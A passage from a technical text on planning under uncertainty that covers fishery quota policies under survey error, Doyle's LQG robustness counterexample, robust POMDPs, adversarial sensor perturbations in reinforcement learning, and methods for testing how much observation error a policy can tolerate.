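But the prediction of 51 has to come from a model of how the stock grows. In the logistic model with r = 0.75, a stock fished down to 50 should recover to about 69 a year later. An estimate of 75 would then be unsurprising, and the four estimates near 50 would need explaining. The example makes sense for a stock that grows very little. For a faster-growing stock, the same five estimates could justify a different quota.

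### The paradox

Clark and Kirkwood tried to add measurement error to Reed's problem in 1986. They expected greater uncertainty to lead to smaller quotas, but found the opposite for some stock levels. They wrote that their results "appear to contradict the conventional wisdom" of resource management.

Sethi, Costello and colleagues found something similar in *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty* (2004), a working paper published as an article the following year. Their fishery had a growth rate of 1 and a discount rate of 5%, so the best escapement with exact measurements was 47.5. When estimates could be up to 50% too high or too low, the best policy closed the fishery only if the estimate fell below about 30. At an estimate of 45, it allowed a catch of roughly 10, while constant escapement allowed none.

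Allowing some fishing at an estimate of 45 makes some sense, because the true stock could be anywhere between 30 and 90. If it is 90, closing the fishery wastes a large catch. If it is 30, the best quota is zero, and a quota can't go below zero to offset the large one that would be best at 90. The way Sethi and colleagues modelled the error also favours fishing. Their manager has no prior expectation about the stock, and with errors of this kind an estimate of 45 corresponds to an average true stock of about 49, which is above the threshold.

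Memarzadeh and Boettiger present these results as a case for larger catches under uncertainty, but they leave out Sethi and colleagues' finding that their policy left more fish in the sea than constant escapement did when stock estimates were very high. When growth, measurement and the enforcement of quotas were all highly uncertain, Sethi and colleagues' policy earned 433 over 50 simulated years and never wiped out the stock. The best constant-escapement policy earned 306 and wiped out the stock in 57% of runs.

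Memarzadeh and Boettiger blame the paradox on two shortcuts. Clark and Kirkwood assumed that the manager learns the exact escapement at the end of each season, so every year starts from a known stock and uncertainty can never build up. Sethi and colleagues dropped that assumption but let the manager use only the latest estimate, which makes their policy memoryless. Such a manager can't tell whether an estimate of 75 is surprising or expected. Sethi and colleagues pointed out that a manager who used past estimates could only do better, but they found the full problem too complicated and wanted a policy that they could compare directly with earlier ones.

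### One hundred simulated fisheries

Memarzadeh and Boettiger computed the policy without either shortcut, using the SARSOP planner. They compared three policies on a logistic model with r = 0.75:

- constant escapement;
- a quota set at 80% of the level for maximum sustainable yield, which stands for the safety margin in many US fisheries;
- the belief-based POMDP policy.

They ran each policy 100 times with measurement errors of 0, 0.1 and 0.15, where 0.1 means a standard deviation of 10%. Random variation in growth was 0.15 throughout.

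With exact measurements, constant escapement and the POMDP policy performed almost identically and kept the stock near its most productive level. The 80% rule let the stock fall well below that level because it keeps taking fish from a depleted stock. As the measurement error increased, both standard policies left fewer fish, while the POMDP policy kept the stock near the target. At an error of 0.15, constant escapement had the lowest average stock and economic value of the three. The POMDP policy still earned about as much as constant escapement had with exact measurements.

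The 80% rule's earnings hardly changed as the error increased, even though more of its stocks declined, because future catches were discounted. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the study, a fish caught in 50 years counts for only 8% as much as one caught today, so a late collapse barely reduces the total.

Moderate errors alone shouldn't do much harm in this model, because leaving a stock of 40 or 60 instead of 50 reduces the year's growth only from 18.75 to 18. Most of constant escapement's loss therefore probably comes from stocks that collapsed. Memarzadeh and Boettiger report that many runs ended in extinction when the error was large.

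How often that happens depends on the form of the error, which they describe in two ways. In one, the error is proportional to the stock. The estimate would then have to be about 70% too high, nearly five standard deviations from the truth, for the quota to wipe out a typical stock of 69 in one season. In the other, the error and the random variation in growth both have a fixed size of 15 points. A depleted stock can then easily look healthy, and a bad year can remove what is left. A rough calculation with the fixed form gives the stock a 1 in 400 chance of extinction each year under constant escapement. The extinctions therefore seem to depend on the fixed form, and a fishery whose survey errors shrink with the stock would be safer than these simulations suggest.

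### When uncertainty justifies a larger catch

The POMDP policy resolves the paradox because its response to an estimate depends on what the manager expected. Suppose the manager expects a stock of 69 this year, and both survey errors and variation in growth have a standard deviation of about 10 points. A Kalman filter that has run for several years moves 62% of the way from its prediction to the new survey estimate. If the survey estimate is 83, the filtered estimate is about 78, and subtracting the target of 50 gives a quota of 28. Constant escapement would allow 33. If the survey estimate is 55, the filtered estimate is about 60 and the quota is 10, compared with 5 under constant escapement.

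Subtracting the target from a filtered estimate only approximates the best policy, but Memarzadeh and Boettiger found the same pattern in the exact problem. The POMDP policy always allowed less fishing than constant escapement when the manager had expected a stock of about a quarter of the carrying capacity, and as much or more when the manager had expected three quarters. When the estimate matched the expectation, the POMDP quota was about the same or slightly lower. Measurement error can therefore justify a larger quota, but mainly after an unexpectedly low estimate.

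They also tested a manager who trusts the surveys too little. The POMDP policy assumed an error of 0.15 when the measurements were exact, and its average stock stayed very close to that of constant escapement, the best policy in this case. They concluded that overestimating the error is much safer than underestimating it. That conclusion is reasonable for a stock whose growth is nearly flat around the target, since a slightly wrong escapement loses little and uncaught fish are still there next year. The temperature example showed that it doesn't hold for every problem.

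### From simulated stocks to real ones

Memarzadeh and Boettiger then fitted the model to historical data on Argentine hake and European plaice, and calculated what each policy would have recommended, assuming an error of 10%. As the hake declined, constant escapement and the POMDP policy would both soon have closed the fishery, while the 80% rule would only have reduced the catch. When the hake recovered slightly in 1995, constant escapement would have raised the quota at once, and the POMDP policy would have raised it less. For plaice, constant escapement would have doubled the catch in the mid-1980s, and the POMDP policy would again have raised it less. The actual catches were almost always larger than any of the three policies recommended. The comparison doesn't show how the stocks would have developed under the recommended quotas, because the historical estimates reflect the fishing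 that took place.

A larger study in 2019, by the same two researchers with Greg Britten and Boris Worm, projected 109 well-sampled stocks from all oceans to the middle of the century. On average, 55% of them recovered under current practices, compared with 85% under the POMDP approach. In *Artificial Intelligence Helps Manage Global Fisheries*, Hill quotes Britten as saying that the gain comes mainly from a better chance of avoiding catastrophic collapse.

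The 55% is far below an earlier forecast. *Global ocean fish populations could increase while providing more food, income*, from the UW School of Aquatic and Fishery Sciences, quotes a report by fisheries scientists in which 98% of exploited fisheries could reach their population goals by mid-century if governments introduced reforms at once. Memarzadeh and Boettiger doubt such optimistic forecasts when they rely on constant escapement, because that policy did badly in their simulations with errors of only 10% to 15%, less than half the average error they cite for real stocks. Researchers also disagree about whether stocks have recovered on average so far. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) argue in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* that claims of an average recovery depend on how researchers average over very different stocks.

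### When the growth model is wrong

The simulated managers in the first study had the advantage of knowing exactly how the fish reproduced. Memarzadeh and Boettiger kept the model fixed to compare the policies on equal terms. But the POMDP policy uses the model both to choose the quota and to decide how much weight to give a surprising estimate. If the stock grows faster or more slowly than the model predicts, the policy will treat part of the real recovery or decline as measurement error.

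In *Model-based offline reinforcement learning for sustainable fishery management*, Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues object that earlier studies tested each policy in the same model used to compute it. They simulated a fishery with known dynamics to produce 50 years of data on catches and fishing effort. From these data, their program estimated a growth model and computed a POMDP policy. They then tested the policy in the original simulated fishery rather than in the estimated model.

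When past fishing had varied widely, from about 5% to 90% of the stock per year, the learned policies generally achieved at least 85% of the best possible value. This was true even with ten years of data missing and the wrong type of growth equation. The estimated equations often differed greatly from the true one at large stock sizes, but this did little harm because a good policy rarely lets the stock get that large.

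When past fishing had stayed near 5%, the policies were often poor. In a slow-growing fishery, one learned model predicted that taking 40% of the stock each year would give the highest lasting catch. The real stock could grow by at most 30% a year, so fishing at that level destroyed it. Data from light, steady fishing showed too little about how the stock would respond to heavy fishing.

No manager could safely copy the informative history, though, because in the slow-growing fishery the heavy fishing that produced the data had reduced catches to zero by about year 30. Ju and colleagues also tested wrong models without much measurement error, since the catch in their simulation depends only on the stock and the effort, with no random error. Memarzadeh and Boettiger did the reverse. A real manager has both problems, and a wrong model makes it harder to recognise a wrong measurement.

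The review *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* lists a study of Argentine hake by the two researchers that handles uncertainty about the model as well as the stock. Such methods usually choose among a few candidate models, so at least one of those must be roughly right.

The correct model may also change over time. *Extended fisheries recovery timelines in a changing environment* warns that a change in carrying capacity moves the target and is hard to detect from stock estimates alone. It recommends targets that follow the stock's current productivity. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity (2026)* tested this idea on three stocks. Rules that adapted to productivity maintained more fish in poor periods and allowed larger catches when conditions improved.

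### How agencies already deal with the error

Few agencies use constant escapement in its pure form. Memarzadeh and Boettiger say that in the United States it is used mainly for salmon, whose numbers are easier to estimate, and they know of no fishery that deliberately raises quotas because of uncertainty. Their simulations therefore compare the POMDP policy with simple versions of current practice.

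A common alternative is *management strategy evaluation*. Analysts choose a small set of quota rules and simulate each one, including the survey errors, in many models of the fishery. They pick the rule with the most acceptable results across the models. This method can only choose among the proposed rules, but it can use much more detailed models than a POMDP planner can handle, and it doesn't depend on any one model being right.

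The rules often limit how much the quota may change. In one set of tests for Atlantic bluefin tuna, quotas could rise by at most 25% and fall by at most 35% at a time, and stayed the same if the change would be under 5%. Such a limit would have prevented the jump from 1 to 25 without any filter, because the previous quota serves as a simple memory of earlier estimates. It also delays the response to a real change. The OECD's *Management strategy evaluation and management procedures* describes both problems in existing fisheries, where recommended catches often follow errors in the estimates and respond too slowly to changes in the fish stock.

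Stock estimates can also be wrong in the same direction every year, because they come from a model and a mistake in one of its parameters can affect them all. Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2025), in *Testing strategies for incorporating new information in fisheries management*, looked for the parameters that make overfishing limits 25% too high or too low, and tested how quota rules should respond when a new assessment changes the stock estimate.

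Constant escapement copes fairly well with a steady bias. If every estimate is 25% too high, the logistic stock with r = 0.75 settles at an escapement of about 37 instead of 50, and the yearly catch falls by only 7%, from 18.75 to 17.4. However, the smaller stock is more vulnerable to a run of bad years.

### Rules learned by neural networks

Recent work also uses machine learning to search for quota rules in models too detailed for a POMDP planner. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) models walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta, and tracks 20 age groups. In about one of every 40 years, 10 to 30 times as many young fish as usual join the population. The manager sees only a survey estimate of the total weight of fish and, in some tests, the average weight per fish, each with an error of 10%.

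Many small fish can weigh the same in total as a few large ones, so total weight alone can't distinguish these two states. The researchers expected the average weight to help with every objective. They compared neural networks trained by reinforcement learning against a constant catch rate and a common three-parameter rule. This rule allows no fishing below one stock level and a fixed rate above a second, higher level, with the rate rising gradually in between. The table gives the average catch, in kilograms per hectare, over 500 simulations of 1,000 years each. The last column counts only fish more than ten years old.

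| Rule | All fish | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|
| Three-parameter rule, tuned by simulation | 252.8 | 88.5 |
| Network that sees total weight | 250.3 | 92.7 |
| Network that sees total and average weight | 249.5 | 126.9 |
| Constant share of the stock | 237.3 | 96.4 |
| Three-parameter rule, standard settings | 228.6 | 91.3 |

A rule with three tuned parameters produced as large a total catch as a network with thousands. Tuning the three parameters raised the catch by 11% over the standard settings. The catch varied by about 25 between runs, but averages over 500 runs are accurate to about 1, so the gain is real within the simulation.

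Average weight helped only when the objective was to catch trophy fish, where the network given it did about 30% better than any other rule. That network learned to stop fishing after a large group of young fish arrived, and to catch them heavily about 8 to 15 years later. When the objective was a steady catch, adding average weight made the results slightly worse, because the network reacted strongly to errors in the measurement. This was a failure of training, since an ideal policy would have ignored the measurement.

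The search for the tuned rule wasn't perfect either. The rule it found caught fewer trophy fish than the constant rate, even though the search could have chosen a constant rate. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also didn't let any of their rules use earlier surveys, so the results don't test the main advantage of the POMDP policy.

Carruthers (2021), in *Training an A.I. CMP for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, used neural networks to estimate the stock and set the quota as a fixed share of the estimate. Two networks, one for each side of the Atlantic, learned to make the estimate from 57 inputs, including survey trends and past catches. Their training data came from 41,472 simulated histories in 96 models of the fishery, where the true stock was known. On new simulated data, the typical error was about 13% in the east and 18% in the west. In tests, this procedure allowed larger catches than conventional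 procedures did when the stock was productive, and left more fish when it wasn't.

Carruthers warns that the comparison may be unfair, because the networks were trained on the same kinds of futures used in the tests. For example, in some of the models the number of young fish shifts in year 10. A network can adapt to that timing and then do badly if the shift comes in year 20. People who adjust a simpler rule until it passes the same tests can make the same mistake, but a network with 2,017 parameters can be fitted to the tests far more closely. Carruthers suggests that such a procedure needs testing on a separate set of models.

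The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which sets these quotas, adopted its first management procedure for bluefin in November 2022 (NOAA Fisheries, *U.S. Leadership at ICCAT Contributes to Adoption of Historic Management Procedure*, 2022). The four candidates that ICCAT lists as remaining that year included a conventional procedure by Carruthers but not the neural network. The ICCAT (2022) recommendation requires a review by 2028 and every six years after that. These reviews may lead to new survey data, different models or another procedure. For North Atlantic albacore, ICCAT has its scientists check every year for exceptional circumstances.

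## Adding margins for a wrong model or a hostile input

The belief-based fishing quotas allowed for survey errors but relied on a growth model, and if that model was wrong, the quotas could destroy the stock. Any computed policy has this weakness because it is best only for its *nominal model*, the designer's model of the world and the sensors. The designer can add a margin, giving up some performance under the nominal model so that the policy still works acceptably when the model is wrong or someone tampers with the readings.

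### An optimal loop that fails at a 1% error

The best rule for the tank of liquid, u = −0.585y, has a wide margin, though nobody planned it. The rule keeps the temperature stable even if the thermometer multiplies every deviation by some factor between 0.34 and 3.8. By the 1970s, control engineers had proved that linear-quadratic rules acting on the true state always have wide margins of this kind, but they didn't know whether any margin was guaranteed when a Kalman filter estimated the state. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed with a counterexample that no margin is guaranteed in that case.

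His system runs in continuous time and has two state variables, of which the sensor shows only the first:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the correction, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The aim is to minimise the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets how much deviations matter compared with effort. This is an LQG problem, so combining the Kalman filter with the known-state rule is exactly optimal. The known-state rule is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both of its estimates by d times the difference between the actual and predicted readings, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

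Now suppose that the actuator delivers m times the correction that the controller asks for, while the filter still assumes that m is 1. The loop can be stable only if both of these conditions hold:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

With q = σ = 60, both d and f equal 10. The first condition becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, so m must be above 0.92, though the full stability test raises this limit to 0.93. The second becomes 1 − 100(m − 1) > 0, so m must be below 1.01. An actuator that is more than 1% too strong therefore makes the optimal loop unstable. Deviations double about every 16 time units if the actuator is 2% too strong, and about every 4 if it is 10% too strong.

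The instability comes from the filter, which predicts the effect of each correction as if m were 1 and then feeds its error into the next correction. If the known-state rule received the true state, the loop would be stable for any m above 0.2. With the filter, the second condition requires m to be below 1 + 1 ÷ (df). Since d and f are always above 4, no choice of q and σ lets this system tolerate an actuator more than 6.25% too strong.

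A scale error in the sensor does the same damage. The controller is linear, so if the sensor multiplies every reading by 1.02, the controller's output is also 1.02 times as large. With only one sensor and one actuator, the signal passes through both on each trip around the loop, so the extra 2% has the same effect on the total amplification wherever it enters. Extra noise or a constant offset would make the control less accurate but could not make a linear loop unstable.

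### Buying a margin with fictitious noise

Doyle suggested designing the filter for noise that doesn't exist, even though this makes it less accurate. The effect depends on where the designer adds the noise. Exaggerating the real disturbance σ increases d and makes the margin even smaller. Adding a fictitious disturbance to the second equation, where the correction u enters, makes the filter rely less on its prediction of what the correction did, which a wrong m makes inaccurate.

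The table shows the effect for q = σ = 60. The last column gives the increase in the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u² if the nominal model is right.

| Intensity of fictitious noise | Stable for m between | Extra loss at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 and 1.01 | none |
| 3 | 0.90 and 1.02 | 4% |
| 24 | 0.83 and 1.05 | 25% |
| 99 | 0.74 and 1.09 | 63% |

The first bit of margin requires little sacrifice, but each further percentage point requires more. If the engineer knows the actuator's strength to within 2%, even the second row leaves almost no spare margin, so the third is a more sensible choice. If calibration could reduce the uncertainty to half a percent, it would probably be more worthwhile than any of this noise.

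### Planning against nature

Adding fictitious noise is a rule of thumb, and the designer has to check its effect afterwards. A more direct approach is to state which models are possible and compute one policy for all of them. The *uncertainty set* is the list or range of possible models. It might contain every observation model in which the office robot's mail sensor gives false alarms between 5% and 20% of the time. A *robust POMDP* is a POMDP with such a set.

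Researchers describe the search for a robust policy as a game. The decision maker picks a policy to maximise the reward, and an imaginary opponent called *nature* picks probabilities from the set to minimise it. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, pointed out that published algorithms for robust POMDPs rely on different, often unstated, assumptions about when nature chooses.

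Nature may choose once, before the start, or again at every step. In Bovy and colleagues' example of a delivery drone, nature chooses once if a dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, and at every step if the cause is changing wind. When the state is visible and the uncertainty in each state is separate from that in the others, the two versions give the same worst-case value, because neither side gains by remembering the past. In a partly observed problem, the decision maker's actions depend on memory, and nature can exploit that. Bovy and colleagues constructed a small problem where the guaranteed value is 66⅔ if nature chooses once and 65½ if it chooses at every step.

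That gap is tiny, but a variant of Tiger has a large one. Suppose that the player hears the growls through two microphones and that someone may have swapped their cables. The player then hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time if the cables are in place and 15% of the time if they are swapped. If the cables stay as they are, the player can learn which case is true by opening a few doors, and from then on can earn about 1.08 per step, as in the ordinary game. If someone may swap the cables before every growl, they can decide by coin toss, and the growls then contain no information. The best the player can do is listen forever and lose 1 per step. A designer who chose the second version for a fault that can't change would therefore give up about 2.08 per step.

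The guaranteed value also depends on who moves first. In another example from Bovy and colleagues, nature sets a probability that helps one of two actions and hurts the other. If nature must set it before seeing the action, the decision maker can toss a coin between the actions and guarantee an average of 150. If nature sees the action first, the guaranteed value is 30. The first version suits most sensor faults, because a worn part can't respond to what a controller is about to do.

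### One policy for a hundred thousand models

In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) developed a method for problems they call *hidden-model POMDPs*, in which nature chooses a model once from a finite list. All the models share the same states, actions and readings, so one policy can run in any of them.

In one example, a robot has to cross a grid without hitting an obstacle. The robot can't observe its position, but it can detect whether the obstacle is in its current row. A wind sometimes pushes it south. If the obstacle is known to be in the centre, the best policy is to keep going right. If the obstacle could be in any of three positions, a policy computed for any one of them hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two.

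The method looks for a finite-state controller, and chooses its actions and memory changes by probabilities that a program can adjust gradually:

1. Compute how well the current controller does across all the models, and find the model in which it does worst.
2. Adjust the controller's probabilities slightly in the direction that most improves its result in that model.
3. Repeat until time runs out, and keep the controller with the best worst-case result so far.

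Many models differ in only a few places, so in the first step a verification program can evaluate their common parts together instead of examining every model separately, which would be far too slow. This let Galesloot and colleagues handle lists of more than 100,000 models.

For the grid, the method found a controller with two memory states. The controller uses its memory to work out where the obstacle is, and moves up at least twice to make up for the wind. Its chance of hitting the obstacle is at most 2% for each of the three possible positions. On larger simulated problems, Galesloot and colleagues' policies had better worst-case results than the methods they were compared with, and also did better in models that weren't on the list.

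Improving the controller's performance on the worst model can make another model the new worst one, so progress is uneven, and the final controller may be far from the best possible. But the program calculates the controller's worst-case value exactly instead of estimating it from trial runs. If the real world matches a model on the list, the controller will do at least that well on average. Galesloot notes in *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (Robohub, 2025) that the tests used simulated problems with discrete states, and that real applications will often need continuous ones.

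### How much a wrong model can cost

A designer may prefer to keep the ordinary policy and ask how bad it could be. Ross and colleagues' bound answers this for finite models. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity of Filter Kernels and Robustness Bounds*, extended this kind of result to continuous states and readings, with errors in the transition and observation models at the same time. If the decision maker uses the wrong model both to update the belief and to choose actions, the extra cost compared with the best policy is at most

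2γK₁ ÷ [(1 − γ)² × (1 − γK₂)] × (D + 4) ÷ 2 × (ΔT + ΔO).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. ΔT and ΔO are the largest total differences between the true and assumed transition and observation probabilities. The factor (D + 4) ÷ 2, where D is the greatest distance between two states, converts them into an upper limit on the error in predicting the next belief. K₁ measures how sharply the cost of a step changes with the state, and K₂ measures how strongly the next belief depends on the current one. Together, K₁ and K₂ limit the effect of an error in the belief. The remaining factors add up that effect over time.

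This bound is as loose as the earlier ones. With D = 1, K₁ = 1, K₂ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the multiplier on ΔT + ΔO is about 3,600. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted costs of any two policies differ by at most 20, so the bound is informative only if the model misplaces less than about 0.3 percentage points of probability.

The bound is more useful when the model's errors are small, because it shrinks to zero as the model approaches the truth. Demirci and colleagues use it to justify rounding continuous states and readings to a finite list, as planners such as SARSOP require. They also give a version in which ΔT measures how far the model misplaces the next state. This version suits a model whose predictions are all slightly off, provided that the probabilities of the readings change smoothly with the state.

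A nearly correct model doesn't always produce a nearly optimal policy. Kara and Yüksel, in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, gave counterexamples in which a sequence of models approaches the true one in a weak sense, but the policies computed from them don't approach the best result. The formula above excludes such cases by requiring that the states lie within a bounded region, that the transition probabilities change smoothly with the state, and that K₂ be below 1. Doyle's system fails the first condition. Its state can grow without limit, so an error of just over 1% in one number leads to an unlimited loss.

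### Readings chosen by an opponent

Robust POMDPs treat nature as an opponent only to find the worst case, but an attacker who alters sensor readings is a real opponent and may know both the true state and the policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the standard model, the *state-adversarial MDP*. The true state changes as in an ordinary MDP, but at each step the attacker replaces the state that the policy would have seen with another from a permitted set around it. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), most related research defines this set by a fixed maximum error in every sensor value.

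The same model covers accidental errors if the designer wants protection against the worst combination of them. For example, if a car's GPS can be off by up to two metres, the car should avoid the wall for every error within that range, whether or not anyone is interfering with the signal.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the reward an attacker can take away is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities when the reading moves within the permitted set. If no permitted change to the reading alters the action, the attacker takes away no reward, however wrong the readings are. Otherwise the limit is loose. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the constant is 762 times the largest reward, but a policy can lose at most 40 times that reward. The limit therefore helps only if the action probabilities change by less than about 5 percentage points.

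Based on this result, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective for every state in which a permitted change to the reading would alter the action, so the policy learned to respond smoothly. They tested it on simulated robots under five kinds of attack. An ordinary policy for a humanoid robot scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest one. A policy trained with the penalty scored 6,624 and 6,074, so in this task the penalty also improved performance without an attack. Simply showing the policy altered readings during training worked badly. A one-legged robot trained that way for half of its steps scored 174 without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

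A smooth response isn't always possible, because neighbouring states sometimes need different actions. In a small example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker misreports every state so that the policy that is best without an attack always takes the wrong action and earns nothing. A policy that acts at random earns more, since its actions don't depend on the readings. Zhang and colleagues also proved that sometimes no memoryless policy is best in every state, because doing well in one state can require doing worse in another.

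### Why memory helps against false readings

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that when the attacker's behaviour is fixed, its choices become an observation model and the problem is an ordinary POMDP, in which past readings are useful. In the paper's grid world, an attacker could shift the robot's apparent position by one square. The policy that was best when the robot saw its true position repeatedly led it into a trap. A controller with eight memory states, computed by SARSOP for the same attacker, earned nearly the full reward.

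A real attacker could adapt to that controller, so Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker and the policy in turn. The attacker, a second neural network, learned to alter the readings to reduce the reward, and then the policy learned to cope with it. They trained 21 policies for each method and tested each against hundreds of attackers. The table shows the policy with the median result under the strongest attack, for two of their four simulated robots.

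| Training | Ant, no attack | Ant, attacked | Half-cheetah, no attack | Half-cheetah, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Learned opponent, with memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Both | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory alone didn't help. A network with memory and ordinary training scored −513 and −886 under attack. Its training included no false readings, so it wasn't rewarded for checking one reading against another.

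The combined method lowers the half-cheetah's normal reward by 13%. If average reward is all that matters, the method is worthwhile when attacks of this strength affect more than about 15% of runs for the half-cheetah, or about 7% for the ant. A designer who expects no attacks would do better with ordinary training, unless a single failure would be a disaster.

Scores of this kind measure performance only against the attacks that the researchers tried. The strongest attack known in 2020 left the ordinary ant policy with a reward of 268, and the learned opponent of 2021 reduced the same policy's reward to −872. Research on certification tries to replace such scores with proofs, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) is a recent example.

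### Keeping a list of possible states

Another defence uses memory more explicitly, by keeping a list of every state the system could be in, given the actions so far and the largest error that each reading could contain. The decision maker then takes the action with the best worst-case result over the list. Suppose that a robot moves along a numbered corridor and its reading can be wrong by at most one place. A reading of 5 means that the robot is at 4, 5 or 6, so after one step to the right it must be at 5, 6 or 7. If the next reading is 4, the robot must be at 3, 4 or 5. Only 5 is on both lists, so the robot must be there, even though both readings were wrong.

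Averaging over the states on the list would be a mistake here. An attacker can deliberately bring about the worst one, so its weight in an average doesn't reflect how dangerous it is.

Sun and Zheng, who developed this method, applied the worst-case rule both when training the policy and when running it. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) asked which of these two uses provides the protection. They trained one set of action values with the worst-case rule and learned a second, ordinary set from attacked runs. They then ran each set with the worst-case rule and, separately, with the usual rule of taking the action with the highest value for the current reading.

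Most of the protection came from using the worst-case rule in operation, in tests on a grid, a continuous version of the grid and a pole-balancing task. Worst-case training added a smaller gain on the first grid and no measurable gain on the continuous one. Ordinary values with the usual rule did about as badly under attack as a policy trained without an attacker. So, at least in these small problems, worst-case training doesn't remove the need for the computation at each decision. The method also needs a model of how the state changes and a correct limit on the sensor error. If an error exceeds that limit, the list of possible states can omit the true one.

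Venkatesh and colleagues found that the rule was too cautious on the first grid when nobody was attacking. The corridor shows how this can happen. If the readings are correctly 4 and then 5, the robot's list is 3, 4 and 5 at first, then 4, 5 and 6 after the step. The second reading removes nothing, because the two readings also fit a steady error of one place in either direction. The list stays three places long, so the robot keeps avoiding dangers next to positions where it isn't.

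### The price of planning for the worst

In the Tiger problem, it is easy to calculate how much pessimism reduces the reward. Suppose the designer measured the player's hearing as 85% accurate but isn't sure of the figure, and the true accuracy stays fixed. The table gives the average reward per step when the player opens a door after one side leads by two, three or four growls.

| Lead required | Accuracy 85% | Accuracy 80% | Accuracy 75% |
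|---|---|---|---|
| Two growls | 1.08 | 0.15 | −1.00 |
| Three growls | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Four growls | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

If the uncertainty set runs from 80% to 85%, the robust choice is a lead of three. It gives up only 0.10 per step if the measurement was right and gains 0.44 if the accuracy is 80%. If the set extends down to 75%, the robust choice is a lead of four. Compared with a lead of three, this gains 0.02 per step at 75% accuracy and gives up 0.35 at 85%. The worst-case rule still selects four because it uses only the last column.

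The designer also has to choose where the set ends, and the policy can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose the player may wait without penalty, as in the earlier version of the game. With a lower limit of 75%, the robust policy plays and waits for a lead of four. With a lower limit of 70%, every way of playing loses on average in the worst case, so the robust policy never plays, and it earns nothing even if the hearing is as good as the designer measured. The designer has to set the limit from calibration data or knowledge of how the sensor can fail, because it can't be calculated from the game itself.

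People who prefer averaging give each possible accuracy a probability and choose the policy with the best expected result. If the accuracy is either 85% or 75%, a lead of three becomes better than a lead of two once the lower accuracy has a probability of about 8%. A lead of four becomes best only when that probability reaches about 95%. Averaging therefore also adds a margin, whose size depends on how likely the bad case is. Much research on learned policies already judges them by their average results. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes generalisation as average performance over a set of test models, and treats training on adversarially chosen models as a way to improve robustness.

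Averaging has a second advantage when the unknown model stays fixed. The designer can treat the model as another hidden part of the state and include it in the belief. In Tiger, opening a door shows which earlier growls were right, so the player can learn the accuracy and adjust the required lead. A planner that averages can also take into account what an action would reveal about the model. Krale and colleagues found that a worst-case planner may skip a measurement that would be worthwhile under most models.

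The designer also has to choose the probabilities, and limited data may provide little information about the rare cases that matter most. Averaging doesn't protect against a dangerous model that the designer has given zero weight. Averages also hide how the losses are spread, which is a serious objection if one bad run can destroy a fish stock or kill a patient. Past frequencies don't predict what an attacker will do. A designer can combine the two approaches, using a worst-case rule for deliberate tampering and irreversible harm and an average for ordinary uncertainty about error rates. In Robohub, Galesloot, whose method plans for the worst model on a list, names probability distributions over the unknowns as a next step.

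## Testing how much sensor error a policy can bear

Even after adding a margin, an engineer needs to find out how bad the readings can get before the results become unacceptable. The engineer can calculate this from the model, inject errors into a simulation, or estimate the policy's results from records of past decisions. Records are often the only option in medicine, but estimates based on them can make a dangerous policy look better than the doctors' decisions.

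### Starting from the acceptable loss

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, reverse the robust planning problem. They start with a finished policy and a loss its operator could accept, and look for the largest error in the observation model that keeps the loss within that limit. This *Policy Observation Robustness Problem*, as they call it, applies to any policy with a fixed number of memory states, including one written by hand. One case they have in mind is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose designers used QMDP with an approximate observation model.

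The true probability of each reading, in each state and after each action, may differ from the modelled probability by up to a single number, δ. If the player in Tiger has 85% accurate hearing in the model and δ is 0.01, the true accuracy can be anywhere from 84% to 86%. Readings that are impossible in the model stay impossible, so the test doesn't cover a sensor that starts to produce a new kind of reading.

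The policy's worst-case value can never rise as δ grows. Every observation model allowed at a δ of 0.01 is also allowed at 0.02, so a larger δ only adds models that might be worse. Once the policy fails at some δ, it fails at every larger one. The limit is therefore a single point, and a program can find it by bisection:

1. Test the policy at δ = 1. If the loss is still acceptable, no error in these probabilities can do too much harm, and the search ends.
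2. Otherwise, test the midpoint between the largest δ known to pass and the smallest known to fail. At the start these are 0 and 1.
3. Replace one of the two ends with the midpoint, depending on the result, and repeat until they are close enough together.

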